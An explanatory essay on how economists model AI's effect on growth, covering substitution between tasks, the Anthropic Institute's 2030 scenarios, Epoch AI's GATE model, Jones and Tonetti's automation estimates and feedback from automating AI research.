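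The value of σ also depends on the time horizon. In the short run, firms are stuck with their equipment and methods, so a shortage of one task holds up everything else. Over a decade, they can redesign the work. A drug company with unlimited design capacity might produce better candidates, so that fewer fail in trials and it needs less testing for each drug it sells. Such redesign raises σ, possibly towards 1. But long-run estimates of substitution between capital and labour also include tasks that have moved from people to machines, so economists can't simply use them as long-run values of σ.

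The ceiling formula applies σ to a change far larger than any in the data. Capital per unit of labour in Young's figures less than doubled in 34 years, while the formula raises the output of some tasks to infinity and assumes that σ stays constant. Until there is better evidence, it is sensible to calculate every result with σ at both 0.3 and 0.5, and also at 0.75 when the question is about decades, because a conclusion that holds only at 0.3 is weak.

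### The usual mistakes

The formula uses the share of income, but people often put in the share of tasks instead. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American private business in 2023, machines performed 81% of tasks but capital earned only 42% of income, while people earned the other 58% for the remaining 19% of tasks. The 81% is a rough number because they had ChatGPT's research tool list the essential tasks and judge when machines took each one over.

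Suppose AI raises machines' share of tasks from 81% to 95%. If the tasks people did before all earn about the same, the newly automated ones earn 43% of income, so s is 43%. At σ = 0.3, the gain is 27% if no workers move to other tasks. Using the newly automated share of tasks (14%) as s would wrongly give a gain of 7%, and using machines' new share of tasks (95%) would give 261%.

Readers can also easily confuse a share of labour income with a share of all income. Conversable Economist reports Jones's result as a 19% rise in GDP from replacing "50% of economic inputs". At σ = 0.3, the formula gives 19% for a third of all income and 35% for half, so the 50% is probably cognitive workers' share of labour income.

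A subtler mistake is to set σ to 1, as many textbook models do to simplify the algebra. This removes the ceiling on the gain. Even just below 1, the ceiling is too high to be informative. For cognitive labour, the formula gives a 38-fold gain at σ = 0.9 and a gain of more than 2,000-fold at 0.95. The mistake is easy to miss because a model with σ = 1 can still produce forecasts that look cautious. If AI does ten times as much cognitive work, output rises by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.15. But every further tenfold increase multiplies output by 2.15 again, while at σ = 0.3 the first increase captures almost all of the possible gain.

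## Check whether partial automation can give a burst of fast growth

The previous section put an upper limit on the gains but didn't cover how quickly they arrive. With σ at 0.5, automating all cognitive labour could eventually raise output fourfold. If the rise takes 30 years, growth averages 4.7% a year. If it takes ten years, growth averages 14.9%, and if it takes five, growth averages an explosive 32%.

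The limit also determines how long a burst can last. If output can rise by a factor M in total, growth at a rate g can continue for at most

$$T = \frac{\ln M}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years. A fourfold rise is enough for 5.3 years of growth at 30%, or 14.5 years at 10%. Erdil and Besiroglu accordingly list rapid automation over a brief period as a driver of explosive growth in its own right, separate from the expansion of an AI workforce.

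### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models what such a climb might look like in the United States up to the start of 2030. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic, published the paper. The second author is Charles Jones, who also made the weak-links argument, and the model includes weak links, with σ set to 0.5.

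The model counts task instances, or single performances of a task, such as one contract review. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect half of the work that people did in 2024, and people use it for 60% of the instances of that work. AI therefore performs 30% of all instances. That is almost half of cognitive work, since cognitive occupations employ about 62% of workers.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
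|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of their instances performed with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All task instances performed with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving on each of these instances | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of these instances fully automated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
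| GDP growth over the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

AI performs 7.5 times as many instances in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but adds 20 times as much to GDP because it also saves more on each instance. The growth rates are changes in logarithms, so a rate of 15.4% means output rises 16.6% over the year.

The productivity gain is approximately the product of labour's share of income (0.6), the share of tasks affected (0.5), the share of instances performed with AI (0.6) and the logarithm of the cost saving (0.8), which is 14.4%. The exact solution is 13.4%, less than half of the 32%.

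Most of the rest comes from added capital. Automating a task requires building a machine to do it, and by 2030 the capital stock is 56% larger than it would have been without AI. A rough split, which isn't in the paper, weights this increase by capital's average share of income over the period, about 47%. On this split, the added capital multiplies output by 1.24 and higher productivity multiplies it by 1.13, while higher unemployment lowers it by about 5%. Together, the three effects multiply output by 1.34, close to the model's 1.32.

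Unemployment is high because a laid-off software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. If displaced workers could change jobs immediately, output would be about 43% higher than without AI, according to the paper's equations, so slow job changes reduce that gain by roughly a quarter.

The burst comes from the speed of adoption. On the paper's adoption curves, AI performs 1.4% of task instances in mid-2026, 17% at the start of 2029 and 30% a year later, so it takes on another 13% of the country's work in the final year. Output grows about 10% a year on average from mid-2026, and much faster at the end.

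The model probably understates the gains by treating AI and human contract reviews as complements, with the same σ of 0.5 as between different tasks. A firm that can get cheap AI reviews will often need fewer human ones. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops in 2030, and it allows almost no feedback from automated research. It also omits factors that could make the outcome worse, including catastrophic risks, recessions and disruption in financial markets.

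Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that presents the model, some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

### Bursts when automation stops early

Since the scenarios end in 2030, they can't show how long a burst lasts. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, an online essay, addresses this with a 2023 model by Davidson in which AI automates more tasks as the largest training run grows. In the original model, AI eventually automates every task. The essay instead permanently caps the share of tasks that AI can automate and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

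| Most tasks AI can ever automate | Peak growth of world output | Period of growth above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | None |
| 40% | 12% | 2044–2049 |
| 60% | 23% | 2038–2048 |
| 80% | 44% | 2038–2052 |
| 90% | 60% | 2038–2072 |
| 95% | 71% | 2037–2084 |

Growth passes 30% only if the cap on the share of tasks that can be automated is above 60%. With a cap of 80%, people permanently keep a fifth of all tasks, and the world still has 14 years of double-digit growth. In every capped case, the remaining tasks eventually slow growth again.

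Decades of double-digit growth are compatible with weak links, even if only 95% of tasks can be automated. If σ is 0.5, tasks are equally paid, workers can move between tasks and there is enough capital, automating 95% of tasks allows output to rise 400-fold, which is enough for 63 years of growth at 10% a year.

The essay also models a version without a cap, in which some tasks need far more computing power than others. If half of all tasks need up to a billion times more, full automation comes 41 years after double-digit growth begins, and growth still peaks at 37%. The exact figures shouldn't be trusted much, though, because growth peaks at 85% in one of the essay's baseline runs and 109% in the other, and the two differ only slightly in how much they assume AI can automate today.

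*Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a theoretical paper in which machines improve as they gather data, also finds a fast start followed by a long tail. If the capital stock doesn't grow, the share of tasks left to people falls as a power of time. People then lose half as large a share of their remaining tasks in year 20 as in year 10, so the boost to growth fades long before automation is complete. If capital accumulates, the same feedback leads to explosive growth in the long run.

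### What GATE adds

Growth in Epoch AI's GATE model can pass 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. The model's technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes an imaginary planner who divides world output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, computer chips and AI research. More computing power lets AI perform more tasks and adds "digital workers" to each task it already performs. The default σ is about 0.6, and people whose tasks are automated move to other tasks immediately.

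Growth is fast because investment can multiply digital workers far more quickly than the human population grows. With its default settings, the model predicted growth of 23% in 2027, which its developers considered extremely unlikely. They added three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how far automation will go, and nobody can switch tasks. With all three, Epoch AI still found growth of 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks.

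GATE assumes that automation eventually becomes complete, so it doesn't model a burst of growth that ends because people still do some tasks. But its production formula shows how much output could grow if automation stopped at a given stage. With unlimited digital workers, mobile labour and time for capital to catch up, automating 30% of tasks raises output at most 2.5-fold, enough for five years of 20% growth. Automating 60% raises it about tenfold, enough for almost nine years of 30% growth. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), gives a similar timescale, with most of the gains arriving over roughly a decade.

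These results depend on σ staying the same while the economy changes drastically. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, thought many of its qualitative predictions might be fragile if σ changed over time or differed widely across the economy. He also pointed out that automation may create new tasks for people, such as taking part in trials of AI-developed drugs. In that case, the number of weak links could grow as AI takes over the old tasks.

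### Whether adoption and investment can move that fast

The objection about adoption is that firms adopt new technology slowly. According to a Census Bureau survey that Korinek and colleagues cite, only 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025, and most of those used it for few tasks. The extreme scenario requires AI use on affected tasks to rise from 10% to 60% of instances in three and a half years. Legal barriers can also slow adoption. When DoNotPay planned to have an AI system feed arguments to a defendant in court, several state bar associations threatened the company with criminal charges.

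Korinek and colleagues reply that people have recently taken up the leading language models even faster than the scenario assumes. This reply is weak because trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a company around one. A better reply is that slow adoption delays the gain without reducing it, though the delayed gain may no longer be a burst. If the 32% took ten years to arrive, it would add only 2.8 percentage points to annual growth, and over 20 years it would add 1.4. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt explosive growth, but it gives little reason to doubt the eventual level of output.

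Investment looks like the harder constraint. In the model, the capital stock without AI is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so a stock that is 56% larger requires extra capital worth almost two years of GDP, or roughly $65 trillion for the United States. Almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027, so the country would have to install most of this capital in about two years, which is hard to believe even with heavy borrowing from abroad.

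Korinek and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can build in a year or two and finance on world markets. They accept that it implies more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. In their main version, the capital stock rises by 3% for every 1% rise in the rental price of capital, and GDP ends up 32% above its path without AI. The gain is 21% if the capital stock rises by only 1%, and 43% if capital is unlimited at an unchanged return.

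The 21% case still requires extra capital worth more than a year of GDP, but it would produce a large burst, adding more than five percentage points a year to growth since mid-2026. The average wage would end up 9% lower than without AI, because scarce capital would take most of the income.

GATE has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Its planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to their Stargate data centres over several years. Epoch AI suggests that investors may capture too little of the benefit, fear regulation or doubt that automation will go so far, but it can't identify the main reason for the gap. Epoch AI takes the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but it is at least as good a reason to think that real growth would be slower than in GATE.

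### Projecting the peak rate forward

In the extreme scenario, the burst of fast growth comes from AI taking over cognitive tasks, so it can't be sustained once the supply of those tasks runs out. The usual mistake is to assume that growth continues at the rate of its fastest year. Anthropic's web page, for example, describes growth of 15% a year as "leading the economy to double in size every 4.5 years". The paper includes the missing condition, saying that incomes would double every five years "if this rate were sustained".

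The table extends the paper's equations past 2030. It continues the adoption curves until AI performs all cognitive work, keeps the cost saving at its 2030 level, and assumes that robots never take over physical work. It also assumes that displaced workers find new jobs immediately, which is why output in 2030 is higher than in the paper.

| Start of year | Task instances performed with AI | Output relative to no AI | Growth over the previous year |
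|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 17% | 1.20 | 13% |
| 2030 | 30% | 1.43 | 19% |
| 2031 | 42% | 1.71 | 20% |
| 2032 | 51% | 1.96 | 16% |
| 2033 | 57% | 2.14 | 11% |
| 2035 | 61% | 2.30 | 4% |
| Long run | 62% | 2.35 | 2% |

Double-digit growth lasts for five years. Capable robots could start another burst. Cheaper AI would raise the final level of output, but even free cognitive work would raise it to only about 5.7 times what it would be without AI. If the paper's 15.4% growth rate continued until 2050, output would instead be 19 times what it would be without AI.

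## Work out what the last unautomated tasks do to long-run growth

A growth burst ends when machines run out of new tasks to take over. Growth after that depends on the remaining tasks, and above all on whether people continue to do any of them permanently. To study this, Jones and Tonetti estimate how much automation has contributed to American growth since 1950, then use the result in a simulation of the future.

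Jones and Tonetti warned in January 2026 that the numbers in *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) would change, and the March draft revised most of the results. Jones presented newer simulations in May, and the National Bureau of Economic Research issued the working paper in November.

### How much past growth came from automation

The March draft's data cover American private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries (computers, motor vehicles, retail and software publishing) from 1987 to 2017. Total factor productivity in private business rose by 1.2% a year.

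Switching a task to machines adds nothing to productivity at the moment of the switch. If a lawyer's contract review costs $50, a firm adopts a program once the program's cost has fallen to $50, and saves nothing that day. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving. If the program's cost falls by 4% a year, a review costs $33 ten years later. Jones and Tonetti therefore split productivity growth into two parts:

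$$\text{Productivity growth} = \text{baseline} + s_K \times \text{gap}$$

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus the rate of general improvement (Z). The gap is how much faster machines improve than people, and it adds to growth in proportion to capital's share of income, s_K.

Separating the two parts requires an assumption about which tasks machines take over. Jones and Tonetti assume that these tasks use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks left with people. They support this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work that is hard for people tends to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Long calculations by hand, for example, took a lot of labour and were easy to mechanise. But if firms mostly automated tasks that needed little labour, automation released fewer workers than they assume, and more of the growth came from people getting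 better. Jones and Tonetti leave testing this to later research.

The method also requires a history of automation. No statistical agency collects one, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT date the automation of each task. They restricted its list to tasks that people could in principle perform and that existed throughout the period. Averaged over all tasks in private business, machines' share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. People's share fell from 67% to 19%, or by about 1.7% a year.

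At σ = 0.3, that rate adds about 2.4 points a year to the growth of labour-augmenting productivity. That productivity grew 2.3% a year in total, which leaves a baseline of −0.1%. With capital earning about 35% of income, machines must have improved roughly 3.6 points a year faster than people to produce growth of 1.2%.

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken over a new task after 1950. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell from about a third to nearly zero, and further improvement would have added almost nothing to output. At least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. Productivity would have risen by about 12% over the 73 years, instead of about 140%. In the industry estimates, where new automation stops in 1987, the share of productivity growth lost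 ranges from 20% in computers to 57% in motor vehicles.

| Private business | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth per year, at most | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Gap between machines and people, at least | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
| Productivity growth lost by freezing automation in 1950, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | Below 5% |

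The draft leaves the last cell blank, but its other numbers imply the figure. If the gap is only 0.1 points and capital earns about 35% of income, a freeze is guaranteed to remove only about 0.04 of the 1.2 points of annual growth. The true loss could be larger, since all of these are lower bounds. The 87% depends heavily on ChatGPT's dates, which Jones and Tonetti in January called the key "weak link" in their results. The printed instructions for motor vehicles even tell ChatGPT to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, presumably a leftover from the agriculture version.

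The result for σ = 0.5 is also suspicious because a loss of 134% means that productivity would have fallen. A baseline of −0.9% a year would mean that everything except the machines' advantage got worse by almost half between 1950 and 2023. Either σ is below 0.5 or the automation rate is too high. Jones and Tonetti nevertheless used 0.5 as their main value in January. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, attributes "around half" of past growth to automation. The safest conclusion is that better machines on a fixed list of tasks bring diminishing gains, which follows from any σ below 1. It is still uncertain how much of past growth this explains.

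### Three ways automation could end

To model future growth, Jones and Tonetti rank tasks from the easiest to automate to the hardest. New ideas raise the productivity of machines relative to people, and rising wages make it worthwhile to automate harder tasks. Long-run growth depends on the hardest tasks.

If machines can eventually perform even the last tasks, they will at some point be cheaper than people at everything. Output is then proportional to capital, so the number of people no longer limits it. The simulation invests 20% of output and loses 5% of its capital each year. Suppose a unit of capital produces 0.4 units of output a year when automation becomes complete. Capital then grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If machines also become 4% more productive each year, output grows by 7%. After 17 years a unit of capital produces twice as much, and growth is 15%. After another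 17 it is 31%. In the full model, the extra output also funds more research, so machines improve ever faster and growth explodes.

If people keep 3% of tasks forever, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti set this rate at 0.5% a year, a number they chose "via introspection". By then, machines can do unlimited amounts of every other task, but doing more of them no longer raises output. Output rises a lot before growth slows to that rate. Reducing people's share of tasks from 19% to 3% multiplies output by (19/3)^(1/0.7), or about 14, and unlimited output from the machines' tasks adds a factor of 1.26. Under the model's equations, people therefore end up about 18 times as rich as today, even if they never get better at any task. At 2% growth a year, that would take about 145 years.

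People's share of tasks could also shrink towards zero without ever reaching it, which is the baseline in the simulations. Capital's share of income then settles at around 36%, and growth depends on how fast people's share of tasks shrinks. Each halving of that share multiplies output by 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7. Going from 2% to 1% raises output by the same proportion as going from 20% to 10%, which is why the last few tasks matter so much. If people's share keeps falling at its historical rate of 1.7% a year, it takes 41 years to halve and growth stays modest. For output to grow by 30% a year, people's share would have to fall by about 18% a year, more than ten times as fast.

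The model in *Data-Driven Automation*, where machines learn from data, can also approach full automation without reaching it. Here, people keep the last tasks because people cost less than the computing power needed to replace them, even though machines could do the work. Whether automation is complete in the limit depends on σ and on η, which measures how much extra data raises the productivity of machines. If σ is at most 1/η, it is complete. Weak links help, because an essential task with little data stays in heavy demand, so the economy keeps performing it and learning from it. If σ is higher, capital and data can concentrate in a few tasks while people keep the rest. Even then, automation is complete in the limit if tasks are linked across the whole economy, so that data about one helps with the next.

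The effects on growth can therefore be opposite in the two models, even though people's share of tasks approaches zero in both. Automation slows down in *Data-Driven Automation* when the capital stock is fixed, while automation and growth both speed up in Jones and Tonetti's simulations. To predict growth, we also need to know how fast people's share of tasks falls.

### Two simulations

In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation speeds up because higher output funds more research, the research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. They run the model at two speeds. The "past patterns" scenario uses the 3.6-point gap between machines and people in private business. The "like computers" scenario applies the computer industry's 9.5-point gap to the whole economy. The May figures come from Jones.

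| Baseline simulation | January 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past patterns: income in 2040, compared with constant growth | +4% | +3% | +4% |
| Past patterns: income in 2060, compared with constant growth | +19% | +13% | +15% |
| Like computers: growth in 2030 | – | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Like computers: growth in 2040 | – | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Like computers: income in 2040, compared with constant growth | – | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |

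In the March draft, growth reaches only about 2.5% by 2075 if past patterns continue. The growth paths for the three endings look the same for about 75 years, because automation takes longer than that to reach the tasks that distinguish them. At the historical rate, people's share of tasks would take more than a century to fall from 19% to 3%. The acceleration shortens that time, but not enough to matter before the end of this century.

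In a simulation where machines everywhere improve like computers, output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks must stay with people. That description slightly overstates the similarity, because the simulation uses the computer industry's gap between machines and people but not its overall productivity growth of 12.8% a year. The simulation also starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the recent growth of American productivity. The result is best read as output becoming infinite about 40 years after machines in general begin to improve that fast, whenever that may be.

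Whether growth explodes in the baseline depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself:

$$\Phi = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}\left(\theta_\ell + \frac{s_K}{1-s_K}\,\theta_k\right)$$

Here λ and ϕ describe how research effort and existing ideas affect the production of new ideas, and θ_ℓ and θ_k describe how much ideas improve people and machines. If Φ is above 1, output becomes infinite at a finite date. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at nΦ/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. The March draft puts Φ at 2.06 for the computer version and 0.95 for past patterns. With population growing by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 implies that growth eventually reaches 19% a year, although this takes a very long time.

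Because Φ is so close to 1, the long-run forecast is fragile. If capital's long-run share of income were 38% instead of 36%, Φ would pass 1 and growth would explode. If ChatGPT's automation rate were halved and everything else stayed the same, Φ would be about 0.57 and long-run growth 1.3%, by the paper's approximation. In the January draft, where σ was 0.5, Φ was 1.40 and income became infinite after 178 years. The revision therefore replaced an eventual explosion with steady growth, but changed income in 2060 by only a few per cent. Forecasts for the next few decades are much less sensitive than those for the distant future, at least if past patterns continue.

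### Criticisms of the model

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, which responds to the January draft, objects mainly to how the model treats ideas. Coey expects research to concentrate on the bottlenecks, but the model doesn't allow this, because it has a single stock of ideas and each new idea improves machines at every task in the same proportion. One reply is that companies have always had an incentive to fix bottlenecks, because they are expensive, and the historical automation rate already includes those efforts. This reply is weaker if AI makes research easier to redirect than it was when it depended on specialists who took years to train.

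Coey also doubts that discovery will keep working the same way. Jones and Tonetti set ϕ at −2, so when the stock of ideas doubles, the same research produces only a quarter as many new ones. If AI helped scientists find and combine earlier work, ϕ might rise. At −1, Φ would be 1.43 even if past patterns continued, and growth would explode. Coey offers anecdotes for such a change but no measurements. Still, the slow result depends heavily on a parameter estimated before AI did much research.

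His proposal to add digital workers changes less than it seems to, because the model already counts AI systems as capital. It would matter if digital workers could increase faster than other capital or do tasks that other machines can't. A more serious limitation is that research in the model uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy. AI in the model therefore can't automate AI research before it automates nursing, which rules out the rapid self-improvement that many AI researchers expect.

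Better machines may also make people faster at the tasks they keep. Jones and Tonetti justify a slow rate of human improvement by asking how much better a graduate today would be at writing essays or inverting matrices, without a computer, than a graduate in 1950. That is a fair test for tasks that a person or a machine does alone, but it is less convincing for nursing, where a good monitor lets one nurse look after more patients. If such help raised human improvement from 0.5% to 2% a year, an economy in which people kept 3% of tasks forever would still grow at today's rate.

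Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model but disputes its timing. The data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect of AI that can learn many different tasks. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some work for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or caring for a patient with dementia at night. Bayesian Investor expects machines to be more productive than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth, and says the model would then produce the forecast of 30% growth by 2040.

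A rough calculation supports this. Suppose machines perform every task from 2030 and improve by 10% a year, as in the computer version. If a unit of capital produces 0.4 units of output at the start, it produces 1.09 by 2040. Capital then grows by about 17% a year. With the 10% improvement, output grows at an instantaneous rate of 27%, or about 31% over a full year. So this disagreement is almost entirely about when robots will be able to do the remaining physical work, and σ is hardly relevant to it.

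The evidence on that question is thin. Bayesian Investor relies on measurements by the evaluation group METR, which show AI completing increasingly long tasks, and claims that the pattern extends from cognitive to physical work. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles. This is only one example, but it concerns a physical task that many companies had strong reasons to automate. Moll and Imas agree that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but expect it to affect output with "long and variable lags".

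### Growth before the last task is automated

Even if explosive growth requires automating almost every task, AI could have large effects sooner. Conversable Economist reads Jones as implying that the effects on growth will look relatively modest for years, perhaps a couple of decades. That fits the simulation based on past patterns, but not the one based on computers, in which income is more than double its earlier trend by 2040.

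The modest figures understate automation's effect because they show only income gains above a trend that automation helped to produce. In the March draft, income in 2060 is 13% above that trend, but the trend alone more than doubles income between 2020 and 2060. If machines stopped taking over new tasks, much of that growth would also disappear.

Growth can also be fast while people still perform some tasks. In the computer version of the baseline, the model's equations imply that people still perform roughly 8% of tasks in 2040, when growth is close to 10%. By 2050 they perform 3 or 4%, and income is more than seven times its earlier trend.

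## Add the automation of research

Jones and Tonetti's simulations leave out the possibility that AI automates AI research first, which many AI researchers expect because nearly all of that work is done on computers. AI that improved itself might then automate the remaining tasks in years instead of decades.

### When automated research makes growth explode

Aghion and colleagues give the production of ideas its own equation:

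$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{\phi} \times R$$

A is the stock of ideas and R is research effort. If ϕ is negative, every new idea makes the next one harder to find.

Suppose machines perform every research task, so that R equals the amount of capital, while people still produce all the goods. New ideas raise output, some of that output becomes new machines, and the machines find more ideas. This loop leads to a growth singularity if ϕ is above zero, but each round is weaker than the one before if ϕ is below zero. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole American economy implies a ϕ of about −2, so in this model even fully automated research would not make growth explode by itself. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing, where AI may solve a problem with the fishermen but doesn't change what is in the pond. They also see reason for optimism because an AI system could master far more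 existing knowledge than any one scientist.

Growth can also explode when machines perform only some of the tasks, provided that σ is 1. Let β be the share of research tasks that machines perform and α their share of the tasks in producing goods. If output is proportional to ideas, there is a singularity when

$$\frac{\beta}{(1-\alpha)(1-\phi)} > 1$$

With ϕ at ½ and equal shares in both activities, machines need to perform just over a third of the tasks. With ϕ at −2 they need more than three quarters. (The published proof contained an error, but the economist Philip Trammell supplied a correct one.)

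If σ is below 1, a single research task that only people can do prevents the singularity. Machines may generate a million drug candidates a day, but if people still have to run the trials, progress eventually depends on the number of people running them. Automating more of the other tasks then raises the level of technology without raising its long-run growth rate.

The hard task doesn't have to be one that people perform. Aghion and colleagues point out that computing speeds rose by a factor of about 100 billion after the Second World War, while power plants became only modestly more efficient and face a physical limit on how much heat they can turn into work. A superintelligent system would face the same limit.

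### Bottlenecks inside research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much AI could speed up research that has such bottlenecks. He was a co-author of the chapter with Aghion and is a different economist from Charles Jones. His model gives a laboratory a fixed budget, which it divides between people and machines, including microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. If AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that used to take a share s of the budget, the rate of progress rises by a factor of

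$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

This formula is the same as the one for an economy whose displaced workers move to other tasks, because the laboratory also moves its money to the tasks AI can't do.

About two thirds of research spending in the United States goes to people. The table's σ = 0.5 column uses Benjamin Jones's assumption about bottlenecks, and the other two columns apply his formula with other values of σ.

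| Research tasks at which machines become infinitely good | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that machines already perform | 1.8 | 2.25 | 5.1 |
| Those and 25% of people's tasks | 2.7 | 4 | 16 |
| Those and 50% of people's tasks | 4.8 | 9 | 81 |
| Those and 90% of people's tasks | 48 | 225 | 51,000 |

For a tenfold acceleration, AI has to take over slightly more than half of what researchers now do if σ = 0.5, and 70% if σ = 0.3. The first row also rests on the generous assumption that every microscope and laboratory building becomes infinitely productive. If AI can perform only half of the machines' tasks, progress speeds up by 44% instead of 125%.

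These limits differ by field. Benjamin Jones expects superintelligence to speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where almost all the work is thinking, but perhaps only modestly in drug development or particle physics, where much of the work is running experiments.

In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) also divides research into four stages: finding questions, having ideas, designing tests and running them. He multiplies the stages' productivities together and concludes that a bottleneck at any stage constrains the whole. But multiplication is the σ = 1 case, in which a tenfold improvement in one stage makes research ten times as productive even if the other stages never improve. So his formula can't produce the kind of ceiling Benjamin Jones finds.

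Even the 225-fold acceleration is temporary if ideas get harder to find. Suppose it applied to all research, technology had been improving by 1% a year, and the research budget stayed the same. With the returns that Bloom and colleagues estimated, technology would double in about 13 months, but a fivefold improvement would take more than 20 years. In the long run, technology would be about 5.7 times as advanced as without AI. Partial automation of research therefore produces a burst of growth, just as partial automation of production does.

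### Feedback between software, hardware and output

General technology may be the wrong place to look for an explosion, because AI research improves the researchers themselves. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several kinds of research that speed each other up. Growth explodes in their model if

$$f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + \frac{f_A r_A}{1-\alpha} > 1$$

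Each f is the share of people's tasks that AI performs in one of four sectors: the production of goods and services (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and general research (A). Each r is the return to research, the percentage by which a technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%. Labour's share of income is 1 − α.

The condition comes from tracing an increase in the AI workforce through the feedback loop. The size of that workforce depends on how efficient the software is, how much computing a dollar buys and how much the economy spends on computing. Suppose the workforce grows by 1%. If AI performs a share f_S of software research, research effort there rises by f_S per cent and software improves by f_S × r_S per cent. Hardware works the same way. Output rises by f_Y per cent because AI also produces goods and services, and it rises again because general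 research makes everything more productive. Dividing the effect of general research by 1 − α accounts for the extra capital that a richer economy builds. If better software, better hardware and higher output together enlarge the AI workforce by more than 1%, each round of growth is bigger than the one before.

Davidson and colleagues set the return at 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general research, and labour's share of income at 60%. The hardware figure fits the history of computer chips. The eighteenfold rise in chip research that Bloom and colleagues found is just over four doublings, and the number of components on a chip doubled about 20 times in the same period.

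| Sector in which AI performs every task | Feedback from a 1% larger AI workforce |
|---|---|
| Goods and services | 1% |
| Software research | 1% |
| Hardware research | 5% |
| General research | 0.32 ÷ 0.6 = 0.53% |
| All four | 7.53% |

Growth explodes once AI performs about 13% (1/7.53) of the tasks in every sector. If AI works only in software and hardware research, the threshold is a sixth (17%) of the tasks there. If it works only in hardware research, the threshold is 20%.

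Fully automating software research gives a total of exactly 1, so growth from that source alone would neither speed up nor slow down. Automating 5% of the tasks in each of the other three sectors as well raises the total to 1 + 0.05 × 6.53, or 1.33. A 10% increase in the AI workforce then leads to a further 13% increase, which leads to a further 18% increase.

The condition determines whether a singularity occurs, but not when. In the simulations of Davidson and colleagues, it arrives after 16 years if AI performs 15% of tasks in every sector and after nine years if AI performs 20%. If AI fully automates software research and performs 5% of tasks in every other sector, the singularity arrives within six years. It comes sooner than in the 20% case despite the lower total (1.33 against 1.51), probably because software research can start improving AI at full speed immediately.

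*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the 0.32 return to general research won't stay stable and will probably fall towards zero without a major breakthrough. That would hardly matter here, since removing general research altogether raises the 13% threshold only to 14%. The figure for hardware matters far more. If it were 1 instead of 5, the threshold would be 28%. The 5 may be too high, because chip designers are running into physical limits and a better chip design is useless until somebody builds a factory for it.

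### What happens when the tasks are complements

The 13% threshold is compatible with Charles Jones's expectation that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over most of the weak links, because the threshold depends on the assumption that σ is 1. At that value, a 1% larger AI workforce adds the same percentage to research however plentiful AI has become.

When tasks are complements, each f in the condition becomes the share of spending that goes to AI's tasks, which falls as AI becomes abundant. Suppose AI's tasks start with 20% of labour costs in every sector, giving a total of 1.51, well above 1. If σ is 0.5 and AI takes over no new tasks, a 63% larger AI workforce cuts that share to 13% and the total to 1, so the explosion ends almost as soon as it begins. After a tenfold increase in the AI workforce, the share is 2.4% and the total is 0.18.

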